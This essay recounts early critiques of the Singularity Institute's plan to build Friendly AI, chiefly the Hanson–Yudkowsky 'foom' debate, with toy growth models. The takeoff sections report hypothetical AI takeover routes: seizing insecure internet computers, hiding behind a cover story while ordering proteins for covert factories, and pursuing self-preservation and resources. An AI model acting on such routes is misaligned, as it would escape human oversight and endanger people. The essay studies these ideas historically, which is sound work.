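# Early outside critiques of the Singularity Institute's plan to build Friendly AI itself

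## What the institute planned, and who objected

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American nonprofit that studied what would happen if someone built a machine more intelligent than any human, and how to make such a machine safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded it in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Around 2011 it was spending about $500,000 a year. In the long run, it hoped to lay the groundwork for a small team that would build a safe superhuman AI before anyone else built an unsafe one.

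Between 2008 and 2013, an economist, an AI developer, a charity evaluator and two regulars of the institute's web forum argued against this plan on different grounds. Most of them accepted a surprising amount of the institute's reasoning.

### The argument for Friendly AI

The reasoning starts from an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. A machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity could also design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* quotes Good's conclusion that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

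The institute called the mechanism recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and then uses the improved design to improve itself again. Ordinary engineering lacks this loop, since a team that builds a faster chip gets a better tool but doesn't become any cleverer. Muehlhauser and Bostrom explain in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that an AI that improves itself also improves the intelligence that does the improving. If the loop runs fast enough, the result is a hard takeoff, or "foom", in which the AI goes from modest to vastly superhuman ability in hours to weeks, too fast for people to react. An AI that emerged from this far ahead of everyone else might become a singleton, a single decision-making power at the top of the world that no rival can overturn.

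In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky still agreed with an earlier writer that there had been very little attempt to treat Good's thesis formally.

Nor does Good's idea tell anyone to build anything. For that the institute needed further premises, and it had scattered them over years of essays. The AI developer Ben Goertzel complained in 2010 that he had never seen the argument laid out clearly and had to construct it for himself (Goertzel, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), did so in four points). Two years later Holden Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, also had to write his own summary. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work humans do, or more, and it runs roughly like this:

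1. There is some chance that in the next 20 to 100 years someone will create an AGI vastly more intelligent than humans.
2. This AGI will probably have a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score, and it will act to bring about the outcome with the highest score.
3. Its intelligence will make it so powerful that humans cannot stop it from reshaping the world to suit that function.
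4. The things humans value are a tiny part of all the things a machine could aim at. Unless its designers take great care, it will aim at something else and in effect wipe out humanity.
5. It is therefore crucial to have a theory of "Friendliness" ready for the first powerful AGI. Whoever develops the theory can use it to build a safe AGI directly, or can pass it on to others.

The claim about timing was the most cautious of these. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), writing for the institute, said only that humans "may" create human-level AI this century and that an intelligence explosion might follow soon after. One of Karnofsky's main objections was to the easily overlooked claim that an AGI will have a utility function at all.

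Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue that even a machine with an odd but harmless-sounding goal could be a threat. Staying in existence, acquiring resources and becoming more intelligent are useful steps towards almost any goal, so nearly any advanced AI would have reason to take them. Goertzel's reconstruction adds two ideas he had often heard from people around the institute. The first is that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to care about humans. The second is that human values are so complex and fragile that getting them slightly wrong might be no better than getting them very wrong.

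The institute called the alternative Friendly AI (FAI), an AGI whose goals are in harmony with what humans want. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, had already used "Friendly" to mean benevolent. The opposite is Unfriendly AI (UFAI). In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson wrote a blog post that treated "unfriendly" as a matter of one competitor dominating the rest. Yudkowsky objected in a comment, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), that the word refers to a machine's final values and behaviour. He said a mind more powerful than everything else on the planet could be perfectly Friendly so long as it did not kill people or order them about. Hanson reworded his sentence. Under Yudkowsky's definition, a machine nobody could overrule was compatible with the institute's idea of success.

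Goertzel's version of the argument includes a hard takeoff and the requirement that the design be *provably* Friendly. Karnofsky's version mentions neither, so it would also cover an AGI that took thirty years to become unstoppable. But a slow rise would give people time to test early systems and correct them, which makes it much less clear that the theory has to be finished first. The argument therefore depends more on the speed of the takeoff than Karnofsky's summary suggests.

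### From theory to construction

If all of this is right, someone should develop a theory of Friendliness. But to conclude that the institute should build the machine, one must also assume that a small team could reach AGI first and that this particular team would be fit for the job. Much of the criticism targets these assumptions, so it matters whether the institute really held them.

The Singularity Institute planned from the beginning to build Friendly AI itself. *The Plan to Singularity*, an early document by Yudkowsky, includes a note written after the institute's creation in July 2000. The note replaces an earlier plan for an open-source AI industry with one for a "seed AI" "designed by a private research team". A seed AI is a starting program meant to improve itself. In a mailing-list message from around 2001, Yudkowsky described a closed-source project and said that coding the AI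 would require deep understanding from everyone on the team.

The clearest written programme is the Singularity Institute's *Research Areas* (2011), a page from the institute's website that a blogger copied in April 2011. It divides the work into two phases. Phase I is mostly theory and tools, including a mathematical formalisation of Friendly AI, an account of when a system's goals stay the same while it rewrites itself, programming languages that allow proofs of correctness, and tests of ethical behaviour in a simulated world. AGI design and engineering would be the "central focus in Phase II". For the machine's goals, the page refers to Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal for deriving a top-level goal from the collective desires of a population, but says the idea exists only informally. The page may reflect Goertzel's period at the institute more than Yudkowsky's own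 intentions, since it cites Goertzel's work and proposes to raise "baby AGIs" by teaching them, which was Goertzel's approach.

Yudkowsky told readers that the institute's goal was to build a Friendly AI (FAI), because someone had to do it. According to Karnofsky's notes of a February 2011 conversation, the institute's representatives told him that their mission was ultimately to make sure that FAI "gets built before UFAI" (unfriendly AI).

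Six months later, the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) did not mention the intention to build an AI. It gave the institute's mission as ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence "benefits society", and proposed to solve open problems in Friendly AI theory, recruit people and money, and run the organisation better. The institute released the plan on 26 August 2011 in an effort to be transparent, according to MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), and later declared it obsolete.

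The institute had probably not changed its mind about building Friendly AI itself. The plan covers near-term work, so a project that was years away had no natural place in it. In December 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, who had just become executive director, did say that the institute was not relying on Friendly AI alone, in answer to a question about other routes to a good outcome (*Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*). But according to notes of an October 2013 strategy conversation from Open Philanthropy (2013), a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell, Yudkowsky expected certain insights to come only "from trying to build the systems".

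The institute's representatives told Karnofsky in February 2011 that publishing knowledge of general use for building AGI could be dangerous and work against their mission. This belief gave the institute another reason to lean towards building the AI itself, which grew stronger the less it could share of what it learned.

### How far the plan had got

In that same February interview, the representatives said they were still trying to lay "the basic groundwork" for a project to build an FAI. Once that was done and they had the right team, the project could cost several million dollars a year, several times the whole institute's spending at the time. They had no immediate plans for more funding. Their theoretical work focused on the unanswered question of how to build something that keeps modifying its own source code while holding a constant overall goal. Yudkowsky was writing two books on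 rationality and planned to attend a conference on AGI, hoping to make contacts for an FAI team "down the line".

The strategic plan of that August was similarly modest. If fundraising rose by $500,000, the institute would hire two more full-time researchers, run a summer programme for mathematically gifted young people and offer prizes for solving important problems. Yudkowsky would return to Friendly AI research after finishing the books.

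By December Muehlhauser could list some of the open problems. How can an agent make optimal decisions if it can edit the code that makes its decisions? How can an AI keep the same goals when its picture of what the world contains changes? How do you make an AI care about the outside world, not just a reward signal? He said the institute still wanted to write up these problems in full technical detail but lacked the researchers and money. He also said experiments with AI systems would, for now, distract from the mathematics.

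Asked what the institute would do with $10 million or $100 million, he guessed that it would try to persuade the world's leading mathematicians, physicists, AI researchers and philosophers, hire those it convinced, and bring them together in one building under "Oppenheimer-type research administrators". J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and the comparison gives a fair idea of the scale on which the institute's leaders liked to think. Critics could not point to flaws in a design, because the team did not yet exist and nobody had written the theory. They had to argue from the history of technology, the general record of untested plans and what they could see of the institute itself.

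### The critics

None of the main critics was a complete outsider.

Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote for the blog *Overcoming Bias* with Yudkowsky. He doubted that one small project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. Goertzel was developing his own AGI, OpenCog, which the institute had helped to fund. He had held the title of Director of Research at the institute, though he said he never directed any of its research except OpenCog, and he was still an adviser when he published his criticism.

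Jonah Sinick and Alexander Kruel complained on LessWrong about the institute's secrecy and its distance from the wider world. The institute's strategic plan lists the forum among its key achievements. Kruel, posting as XiXiDu, asked three of the questions that Muehlhauser answered in December 2011, including the one about money.

Of these critics, Karnofsky had the weakest ties to the institute. He was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, and he looked into the institute because people kept asking GiveWell to assess it. Even so, he told its representatives in 2011 that he agreed with many of their most controversial views, including that unfriendly AI threatened human existence. He published his 2012 critique only on LessWrong, and Muehlhauser read a draft.

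This closeness is mostly a strength, because the critics had taken the trouble to understand the argument, which few others had. It also means that the surviving debate leaves out a large group. Karnofsky remarked in the 2011 interview that the better-known people who ought to be in a position to judge the institute's arguments mostly seemed to ignore them. They might have thought the arguments were bad, or they might never have looked at them.

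### Timeline, 2008 to 2013

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2008 | The institute and Goertzel's company Novamente provide the first funding for OpenCog; Goertzel takes the title of Director of Research. |
| 12 November 2008 | Hanson publishes "Fund UberTool?", the first post in his debate with Yudkowsky. |
| 2010 to 2011 | Sinick and Kruel criticise the institute on LessWrong. |
| 29 October 2010 | Goertzel publishes his post on the "Scary Idea". |
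| February 2011 | Karnofsky interviews Jasen Murray and other representatives of the institute. |
| 2011 | Karnofsky debates the institute's case with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor; Hanson and Yudkowsky debate in person. |
| 26 August 2011 | The institute releases its strategic plan. |
| 10 December 2011 | Muehlhauser, newly executive director, answers questions from LessWrong readers. |
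| May 2012 | Karnofsky explains on LessWrong why GiveWell does not recommend the institute. |
| By September 2012 | Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky publish replies to Karnofsky. |
| 2013 | The institute becomes MIRI and publishes the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate as a book. |
| October 2013 | Karnofsky and Yudkowsky take part in a conversation about MIRI's strategy. |

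## Hanson's comparison with a company that improves its own tools

Hanson opened the debate on 12 November 2008 with a post called "Fund UberTool?", which did not mention AI. He asked his readers to imagine they were venture capitalists looking at an unusual business plan. He followed it with three more posts by 16 November, and he and Yudkowsky reprint all four, with some of the comments, at the start of their book.

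The plan comes from UberTool, an imaginary company that makes tools for making tools. Hanson said that one type of tool "aids" another if people use it to improve the other. Tools can aid each other in a circle. For example, better machine tools make better engines, which drive better machine tools. If the circle is short and the help is strong, the whole set can improve very quickly, which Hanson called a storm of mutual improvement. He thought most storms soon die down, and that at most three in human history had been large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

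UberTool believes it has found the next one. It plans to spend millions improving its set of tools, selling a few minor patents along the way but keeping the important improvements for its own developers. It will continue in private until its costs are low enough that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. With gains that large, even a tiny chance of success might justify an investment. So Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance.

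Yudkowsky answered in a comment that UberTool would have to be doing something as momentous as the first appearance of animal or human brains. Hanson's list of great transitions also included farming, which Yudkowsky thought was too low a standard. He would also distrust a founder who talked about discounted cash flows, since someone who really believed in such a tool wouldn't act that way. An investor could learn from this how big the invention has to be, but not much about how to recognise one. Yudkowsky admitted in the same comment that people in the venture business have a motive to exaggerate.

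### Douglas Engelbart's team

The next day Hanson gave a real example, Douglas Engelbart, who is best known for inventing the computer mouse. Of the people Hanson knew of, Engelbart had come closest to carrying out an UberTool plan. In 1962 Engelbart published *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a proposal to use computers to make people better at solving hard problems. In a passage quoted by Nielsen (2015), Engelbart said he meant a whole way of working rather than "isolated clever tricks". People would use hunches and trial and error together with better concepts, better notation and powerful machines.

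Engelbart's team would build such tools, use them in its own work and so build better ones. In 1968 it showed the results to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. They saw the first mouse shown in public, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing.

If any group had an UberTool, Engelbart's did. He understood what computers were good for long before most people, his tools helped improve one another unusually directly, and a skilled team worked on them for years. Hanson gave him credit for never suggesting that the team might take over the world, but asked what odds an observer at the time should have given that outcome.

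Engelbart's team came nowhere near that outcome. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Forty years after his original proposal, he was still making a "call for investment" (Engelbart 2002, *Improving Our Ability to Improve*).

In *Friendly Teams*, his post of 15 November, Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of people who build and use the tools. He didn't think Engelbart had missed some crucial idea, and he doubted that it would have made much difference if Engelbart had travelled forward in time to see modern tools demonstrated. Seeing that clicking on a word opens another document wouldn't have taught Engelbart all the ways the software would crash, or what its first ten thousand users would misunderstand.

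Hanson also observed that the tools didn't seem to have made the team radically productive even at improving its tools, where the feedback loop should have worked best. He granted that small teams had sometimes gained great power suddenly, but he couldn't recall one that had done it by improving its own tools. He then turned to AI. Some people worried that a small team of AI minds, or a single one, would improve itself rapidly and take over the world, and Hanson asked why that was reasonable if the UberTool story was not.

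### What decides how far the winner gets ahead

On 16 November Hanson moved from Engelbart to competition in general. Suppose several firms are designing the next lawnmower or mobile phone. How much better will the best product be than the second best, or the average? The larger the gap, the more each firm should worry that this round of competition will be its last. Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect it. (He didn't always state the direction of the effect, but it follows from his descriptions.)

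| Factor | What it means | Effect on the leader's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Resource variance | Some competitors have far more resources than others | Wider |
| Cumulative advantage | Winning once makes it easier to win again | Wider |
| Grab it first | A resource costs much less to seize and defend than it is worth | Wider |
| Competitor effort | Competitors work longer or spend more before anyone compares the results | Wider |
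| Lumpy design | Quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones | Wider |
| Legal barriers | The law stops competitors from sharing standards, information or inputs | Wider |
| Quality sensitivity | Small differences in quality cause large differences in demand | Wider |
| Network effects | Users want the product that other people use, whatever its quality | Wider |
| Competitor count | More firms take part | Narrower over the second best, wider over the average |
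| Sharing deals | Firms own parts of each other or share values | Mixed: they mind losing less, but they also share more information |
| Interdependence | Firms need inputs from each other, so a winner's suppliers gain too | Narrower |
| Information leaks | Competitors can find out what the best firm is doing and copy it | Narrower |
| Shared standards | Common designs make leaked information easier to use | Narrower |
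| Antitrust | Society limits how much a few firms can win | Narrower |
| Niche density | Each firm can adapt to a different niche | Narrower, since all may survive |

Hanson thought the gap between pioneers and everyone else had shrunk over history. The form of life that now covers the Earth seems to have wiped out every trace of any other, but the pioneers of farming and industry won much less lopsided victories. He attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily, partly because people shared more standards, and he took the trend as a good sign for the future.

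Lumpy design is the factor that bears most directly on Engelbart, and a small calculation shows how strong it can be. The numbers are an illustration and don't come from Hanson. Suppose that a product's quality is the sum of *n* independent contributions of equal importance. Each has an average value μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how far contributions typically fall from the average. The total then has an average of *n*μ but a standard deviation of only √*n* × σ, because good and bad luck partly cancel. The relative spread between competing products is

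(√*n* × σ) / (*n*μ) = (σ/μ) × (1/√*n*).

Suppose σ is half of μ. The relative spread in quality is then 50% if quality depends on one big insight, and 0.5% if it depends on 10,000 small ones. If there are ten competitors and their luck follows a bell curve, the best product would on average beat the runner-up by about 27% of the mean quality with one insight, and by about 0.27% with 10,000.

But the luck cancels like this only if the contributions are independent. If a team has found a better way of doing research, it may be slightly better at everything, so that any two of its contributions have a correlation of, say, 0.01. The spread with 10,000 contributions is then about 5%, ten times what it would be if they were independent, and adding more contributions barely reduces it. An AI that made itself better at every kind of insight would have this kind of advantage, so thousands of small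 insights would no longer protect its rivals.

### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky accepted all of Hanson's factors and added several more. The most important was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for that competitor or changes its design. He thought recursivity, cumulative advantage and differences in structure together explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the new term. He also didn't see why an AI should have more cumulative advantage than a human team with good tools.

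Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to Engelbart ten days later, when Yudkowsky explained the failure with a number he called *k*, which measures how much further improvement each improvement produces. As in a nuclear chain reaction, the process dies out if *k* is below one and keeps growing if *k* is above one.

His simplest example is an optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster. Suppose running it on its own code makes it 20% faster, and the time saved lets it find more shortcuts. The next round brings the total gain to 24% and the one after that to 24.8%, but the total never gets past 25% because *k* is only 0.2.

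Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart's tools had the same weakness. Cutting and pasting text is much easier than retyping it, but most of the work of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments. If Engelbart overestimated the share of labour spent struggling with the typewriter by a factor of ten, an expected improvement of 20% would really be 2%. Yudkowsky wrote that there would have been serious consequences if each mouse click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

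Engelbart's team also relied on other people for most of its progress. It needed chips, electricity and software from outside and could not improve how outsiders made them. If a firm creates only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% boost to its own productivity speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%. Yudkowsky concluded that Engelbart would have failed if he had tried to be UberTool.

That is a large concession, and for ordinary companies it amounts to Hanson's conclusion plus an explanation of why it holds. However, Yudkowsky had chosen his percentages to make the point and hadn't measured anything. Hanson had already questioned an earlier figure, asking whether Yudkowsky really thought that modern computer tools made an office worker only 10% more productive than in the 1950s, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that the only gains that matter are those people can reinvest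 in further improvement. This is the right quantity to ask about, but nobody in the debate had an estimate of it for Engelbart's team, let alone for a future AI.

Yudkowsky looked to the arrival of human brains for a better precedent. He imagined an argument between two observers who have watched evolution for billions of years and now see the first hominids using language. One expects hominids to start designing complex machines within centuries. The other finds this ridiculous, a view that sounds sensible but turns out to be completely wrong. This sceptic argues that nothing like it has ever happened, and that because chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with hominids, they will surely be 95% as good at trading ideas and never fall far behind.

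Hanson replied that chimpanzees fell behind because a species boundary blocks the transfer of useful genes, so the innovations behind human brains could spread only as humans themselves spread. Humans also copy one another's innovations, and this had limited how far the first to have one could pull ahead. Hanson therefore thought the case of the brain depended on information leaks, and he wanted to know why one AI's discoveries would not reach the others. Much of the later debate was about that question.

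Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what makes a precedent relevant. Yudkowsky called the comparison between Engelbart's mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". He thought past trends were a good guide only while their causes stayed the same. Human engineers had produced all the progress in the economic record, and an AI would replace them. He complained that putting brains, farming, industry and AI in a single category already assumed most of Hanson's conclusion. Hanson answered that a new event always differs from old ones in its details, and that people understand it with concepts they have tried out elsewhere. His own concepts came from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them over decades, whereas Yudkowsky had worked out his own and few others had adopted them.

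Hanson thought there was a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%.

### Hockey-stick forecasts

In early December, Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI would improve either too slowly to matter or explosively fast. He thought it unlikely to land in the narrow range between the two, where humans could comfortably follow its progress.

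The argument reminded Hanson of dot-com business plans, which were notorious for "hockey-stick" charts, in which a line runs almost flat and then shoots upwards. In "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans", which Hanson and Yudkowsky include as a later chapter, he imagines a company that has examined a great many models of demand for its product. Nearly all of them fall into two groups, a slow one in which investors lose most of their million dollars and a fast one in which they soon make billions. The company concludes that it's a great investment even if the fast group has only a 0.1% chance.

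If the fast group meant a profit of $3 billion, a 0.1% chance of it would indeed be worth $3 million, three times the stake. But the 0.1% is questionable, because even if explosive models make up half of the models that somebody can write down, that doesn't show how often explosions happen. Very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions, and Hanson thought the investor should start from that record.

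Yudkowsky agreed that the vast majority of AIs would not take off. But he argued that some companies do create enormous demand for their products, so there can't be a universal law that stops Microsoft or Google from existing. He also thought that much of what slows companies down, such as poor incentives, unwieldy organisation and regulation, would not plausibly apply to a single mind. Hanson did not deny that growth is sometimes explosive, but replied that one cause of slowing is much more general, because anyone looking for improvements tends to take the easy ones first.

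Hanson then asked for an exact definition of "recursive". Yudkowsky said that a recursive process has a new feedback loop, running from the final output of a chain of improvements back to the design of something near the chain's start. Minds making minds is recursive in this sense, unlike evolution making minds. Hanson objected that the economy already has such loops. Better transport, for example, allows a larger and more specialised economy, which develops better transport. Hanson seems to have the better of this exchange. If such loops are common, an AI would need an unusually strong one, with a *k* above one, to depart from the usual record, and Yudkowsky's definition gives no way to tell whether it would have one.

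### One failure or a general rule?

Engelbart's team is a single case, and one failure can't support a figure as low as Hanson's 1%. Laplace's rule of succession illustrates this. If someone starts with no idea how often a kind of attempt succeeds, and then sees *n* failures and no successes, the rule puts the chance of success next time at 1/(*n* + 2). That is one in three after one failure, and it falls below 1% only after 99 failures.

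Hanson's confidence therefore has to come from the wider record, including how rarely a storm has changed world growth or a small investment has returned billions. That record is more impressive, but it doesn't give a success rate either, because he never counted how many sets of tools could have started a storm.

Hanson chose the best candidate he knew, so its failure to come anywhere near success supports his argument more than an average candidate's failure would.

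But Engelbart, unlike UberTool, wasn't trying to outpace the rest of the world, and he shared the mouse with other scientists instead of keeping it to himself. His money also ran out, so nobody knows what another thirty years of compounding would have done. Most importantly, he wanted to keep people at the centre of the work. List Apart's *Douglas Engelbart and the Means to an End* quotes the writer John Markoff, who described Engelbart's philosophy as in many ways the "polar opposite" of artificial intelligence, which sought to replace people with machines. On Yudkowsky's account, the unimproved human brain kept Engelbart's *k* low. If so, a project that deliberately kept that brain in the process is weak evidence about one that removes it.

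A closer test that came up in the debate was EURISKO, a program the AI researcher Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s. It worked by rules of thumb and could revise those rules, including the rules for revising rules. It became champion at the war game Traveller without having played a human before. Hanson and Yudkowsky record that Yudkowsky considered it in an important sense more recursive than humans or natural selection. Even so, it stopped improving, and Lenat couldn't get it any further.

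Yudkowsky thought EURISKO fell short because it lacked "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of the possibilities when they search for a solution. He may well be right, but then recursivity alone isn't enough for a takeoff. The AI must also be good enough at research to make use of its access to itself, and in 2008 nobody could say how good that was. Yudkowsky's two successful precedents, the first self-copying molecule and the human brain, hardly outnumber the failures Hanson cited, and neither had to stay ahead of rivals that could read about its progress and copy it.

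Engelbart's failure shows that a head start and using tools to build better tools are not enough to pull ahead, but it doesn't rule out that a self-improving AI could do so. Anyone who expects a small project to win has to explain where the thousands of small insights will come from. Perhaps AGI doesn't need them, although Hanson's list of what he and Yudkowsky seemed to agree on included the idea that a hand-coded AI would take "a few big and lots of little insights". Yudkowsky gave a better answer, which was that the AI would supply them itself.

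An AI can't improve itself until it exists and works well enough to do research. Until then, the institute's programmers would be ordinary people, using other people's chips and software and depending on the outside world for most of their progress, as Engelbart's team did. If Yudkowsky's argument is right, the first sufficiently capable AI might leave everyone else behind, but that is no reason to expect that a small nonprofit would build it.

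## Would one project pull ahead, or would many advance together?

Even a very fast takeoff can leave no single project in charge. In a local takeoff, one project or machine leaves the rest of the world far behind. In a distributed takeoff, many firms, teams and machines share the progress and none dominates. Hanson expected a distributed takeoff and Yudkowsky a local one, and this disagreement was central to their debate in November and December 2008.

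By Hanson's account, he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that somebody should be working on how to make it friendly. Hanson's own forecast for the world economy was extreme by ordinary standards, so he wasn't defending gradual change either.

### Growth that spreads

Hanson saw the long-run past as a series of steady growth rates, with rare jumps from one rate to a much faster one. He counted perhaps four jumps: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Judging by the gaps between them, he thought the world might already be overdue for another. The new jump would take a few years at most, and afterwards the economy would double every week to every month. (An economy that grows by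 4.7% a year takes about 15 years to double.)

Hanson was extrapolating from only four events. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series failed to continue, he put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half. He didn't claim to know which invention would cause the next jump. If it was machine intelligence, he thought it would more likely come from emulations (working computer copies of scanned human brains) than from hand-written programs. He guessed from trends that emulations were two to six decades away.

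The growth series shows that a fast takeoff has precedents, but not who would benefit from one. On that question, Hanson relied on the leaks, shared standards and dependence on suppliers that had limited past winners, and on a view of what intelligence consists of, which he set out in a post called "I Heart Cyc".

Cyc was Douglas Lenat's project after EURISKO, the program that could revise its own rules. Lenat had concluded that AI programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, and that researchers overrated architecture, the basic design of a mind. His team therefore typed in common-sense facts by hand, hoping the system would one day know enough to read and learn for itself. Hanson found this reasonable, and added that Yudkowsky, who greatly admired EURISKO, should take seriously the lesson Lenat drew from it.

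If Lenat was right, a sudden local takeoff is much less likely. A machine could redesign its own architecture over a weekend and still lack most of what makes people capable, which is knowledge that societies have built up over thousands of years. Projects can also buy, license or copy knowledge from one another.

Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He proposed a test: replace every English word in the system with a random string and see what it can still do. A chess computer would play as well as before, but he thought Cyc would be left with a little counting and logic, because its "knowledge" of Paris or France was only a set of labels that meant something to its programmers. Hanson replied that a person would also be unable to hold a conversation if someone scrambled every word they heard and spoke. That is a fair point about the test, but it does little to defend Cyc. Still, Cyc could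 be a bad way to give a machine knowledge even if knowledge is what machines need.

Hanson made the same point in February 2010 in a parody called "Is the City-ularity Near?". The land around New York was worth about $28 trillion in 2006, mostly because people want to be near the other people there, and nobody understands how the city works so well. In the parody, some geniuses discover a deep mathematical theory of cities and design a far better one. Everybody pays to move in, and the geniuses use the profits to improve their theory and eventually conquer the world. Hanson wrote that nobody worries about this because a city works well by getting lots of details right. He thought minds were the same, with so many interdependent parts that no one would know enough to redesign the whole thing at once.

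### Improvement that feeds on itself

Yudkowsky began by distinguishing a designer from what it designs. Evolution designed cats, but cats don't change how evolution works. Human brains produced science, but scientists have the same kind of brain as the first farmers. With a few exceptions, such as sex and writing, the designer has stayed the same while its products improved. An AI that could rewrite its own code would end this separation.

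He gave a simple example. If a sufficiently advanced AI is asked to write a chess program, it will use its existing abilities, as a human programmer would. If it is asked for a better method of storing and retrieving memories, that is also a programming job, but the AI uses such a method itself, so it can install the improvement and start its next job with a better mind.

Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with bonds. An investor who spends the interest every year receives the same amount each time, so total earnings *y* grow in a straight line:

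*y* = *m* × *t*.

If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, the rate of growth depends on how much there is already:

d*y*/d*t* = *m* × *y*, so that *y* grows in proportion to e^(*mt*).

That turns a straight line into an exponential curve. Technology had already grown roughly exponentially while the brains behind it stayed the same, so he expected a steeper curve once technology also improved those brains. He didn't think equations this simple could really describe a self-improving AI, and he declined to give numbers for how fast it would improve.

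He did hold that it would either fizzle out or explode, because a smooth rise would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. The claim looks weaker when one tries it on a simple family of curves (these don't come from the debate):

d*y*/d*t* = *a* × *y*^*p*.

Here *p* measures how strongly present ability speeds up further improvement. If *p* is 1, growth is exponential. If it is above 1, the formula reaches infinity in a finite time, although a real machine would run into physical limits first. For any value between 0 and 1, growth continues forever but keeps slowing in percentage terms. With *p* = ½, *a* = 1 and a starting ability of 1, ability reaches 36 after ten units of time and 121 after twenty. Growth can therefore fall between a fizzle and an explosion without a finely tuned value of *p*. People probably couldn't keep up, though, if one unit of time were a day.

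Yudkowsky's best reason for expecting a high *p* came from evolution. Natural selection, working at a roughly constant pace, didn't take longer and longer to produce each improvement in our ancestors' brains. Human brains are only about three times as large as one would expect for a primate of our size. So it doesn't seem to take a thousand times the effort to make a mind that can do a thousand times as much, at least up to the human level. He admitted that an intelligent designer, unlike evolution, might make the easy improvements first and then slow down.

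Yudkowsky's case rested on added hardware as well as self-improvement. In "Hard Takeoff" he imagined an AI that needs another fifty years to carry out its planned changes. It then takes over badly protected computers on the internet, or earns enough to rent them. Even if 10,000 times as much computing power made it only ten times faster, fifty years would become five, and every later improvement would also run on the larger system. He thought a successful AI might spread onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes, whereas our ancestors' brains took about five million years to grow fivefold.

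He expected the steepest part of the rise to begin when the AI understood the theory of AI as well as human researchers do. It might reach that point partly by improving itself step by step, starting when it was much cruder.

In June 2008, Hanson pointed out a gap in an earlier version of this argument. Yudkowsky had explained why growth might speed up, but not how unequally the gains would be distributed. A world of self-improving AIs that traded with each other could also grow very quickly.

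### Can rivals copy the leader?

On 3 December, in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", Yudkowsky described the future he thought Hanson had in mind, while warning that he might have got it wrong. In this future, many different AIs would each be very good at certain jobs, but none could do everything a person does. They would trade knowledge and skills, and the whole economy would take off together.

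He thought this trade would be very difficult. If two AIs see an apple for the first time and each forms its own concept of it, their thoughts about apples are in effect in different languages, even if both run the same program. Different architectures make the problem far worse. He had been to conferences on AGI and could hardly imagine any two of the designs there exchanging what they had learned. In 2008, people who wrote a new AI program might download some data, but they didn't buy ready-made knowledge to plug into it. Improvements to a mind's own code would be just as hard to sell, since they would fit only that code.

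Yudkowsky also doubted that specialised AIs could do the jobs. A machine that could do biology research as well as a person would need most of the general abilities that let people learn other jobs, so it wouldn't stay specialised.

Even if AIs could trade with each other, he added, humans would still lose out, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a biological brain. People would be like a country that can't adopt new technologies, and a fast machine would have little reason to wait for their slow and unreliable answers. This is a strong argument that a distributed takeoff might be dangerous too, but it doesn't show that one machine would win.

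In "Shared AI Wins", Hanson argued that new technologies usually start out in a confusing variety of forms, as cars did when some ran on steam. As people learn what works, they settle on a few popular designs, and it becomes easier to share parts and improvements. He thought the jumble of designs at AGI conferences showed how young the field was, and that commercial software developers already tried much harder to follow common standards.

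Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much an AI would need from the rest of the economy. Hanson suggested that it would struggle to build the equipment for a takeover unnoticed. Yudkowsky answered that it could invent a cover story, order custom proteins from laboratories that already made them, and use the proteins to build microscopic factories. Hanson said this showed how extreme the assumption was, because a week-old machine that had done nothing visible except order a few proteins would have to know how to build an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's combined.

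A small model makes the disagreement about copying more exact. It is only an illustration, and neither of them proposed it. Let *L* be the leader's ability and *F* the follower's. The leader grows at a rate *r*, and the follower would grow at a slower rate *s* if left to itself. Each year copying also closes a fraction *c* of the gap:

d*L*/d*t* = *r* × *L*

d*F*/d*t* = *s* × *F* + *c* × (*L* − *F*).

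In the long run the follower's ability settles at a fixed share of the leader's:

*F*/*L* = *c* / (*c* + *r* − *s*).

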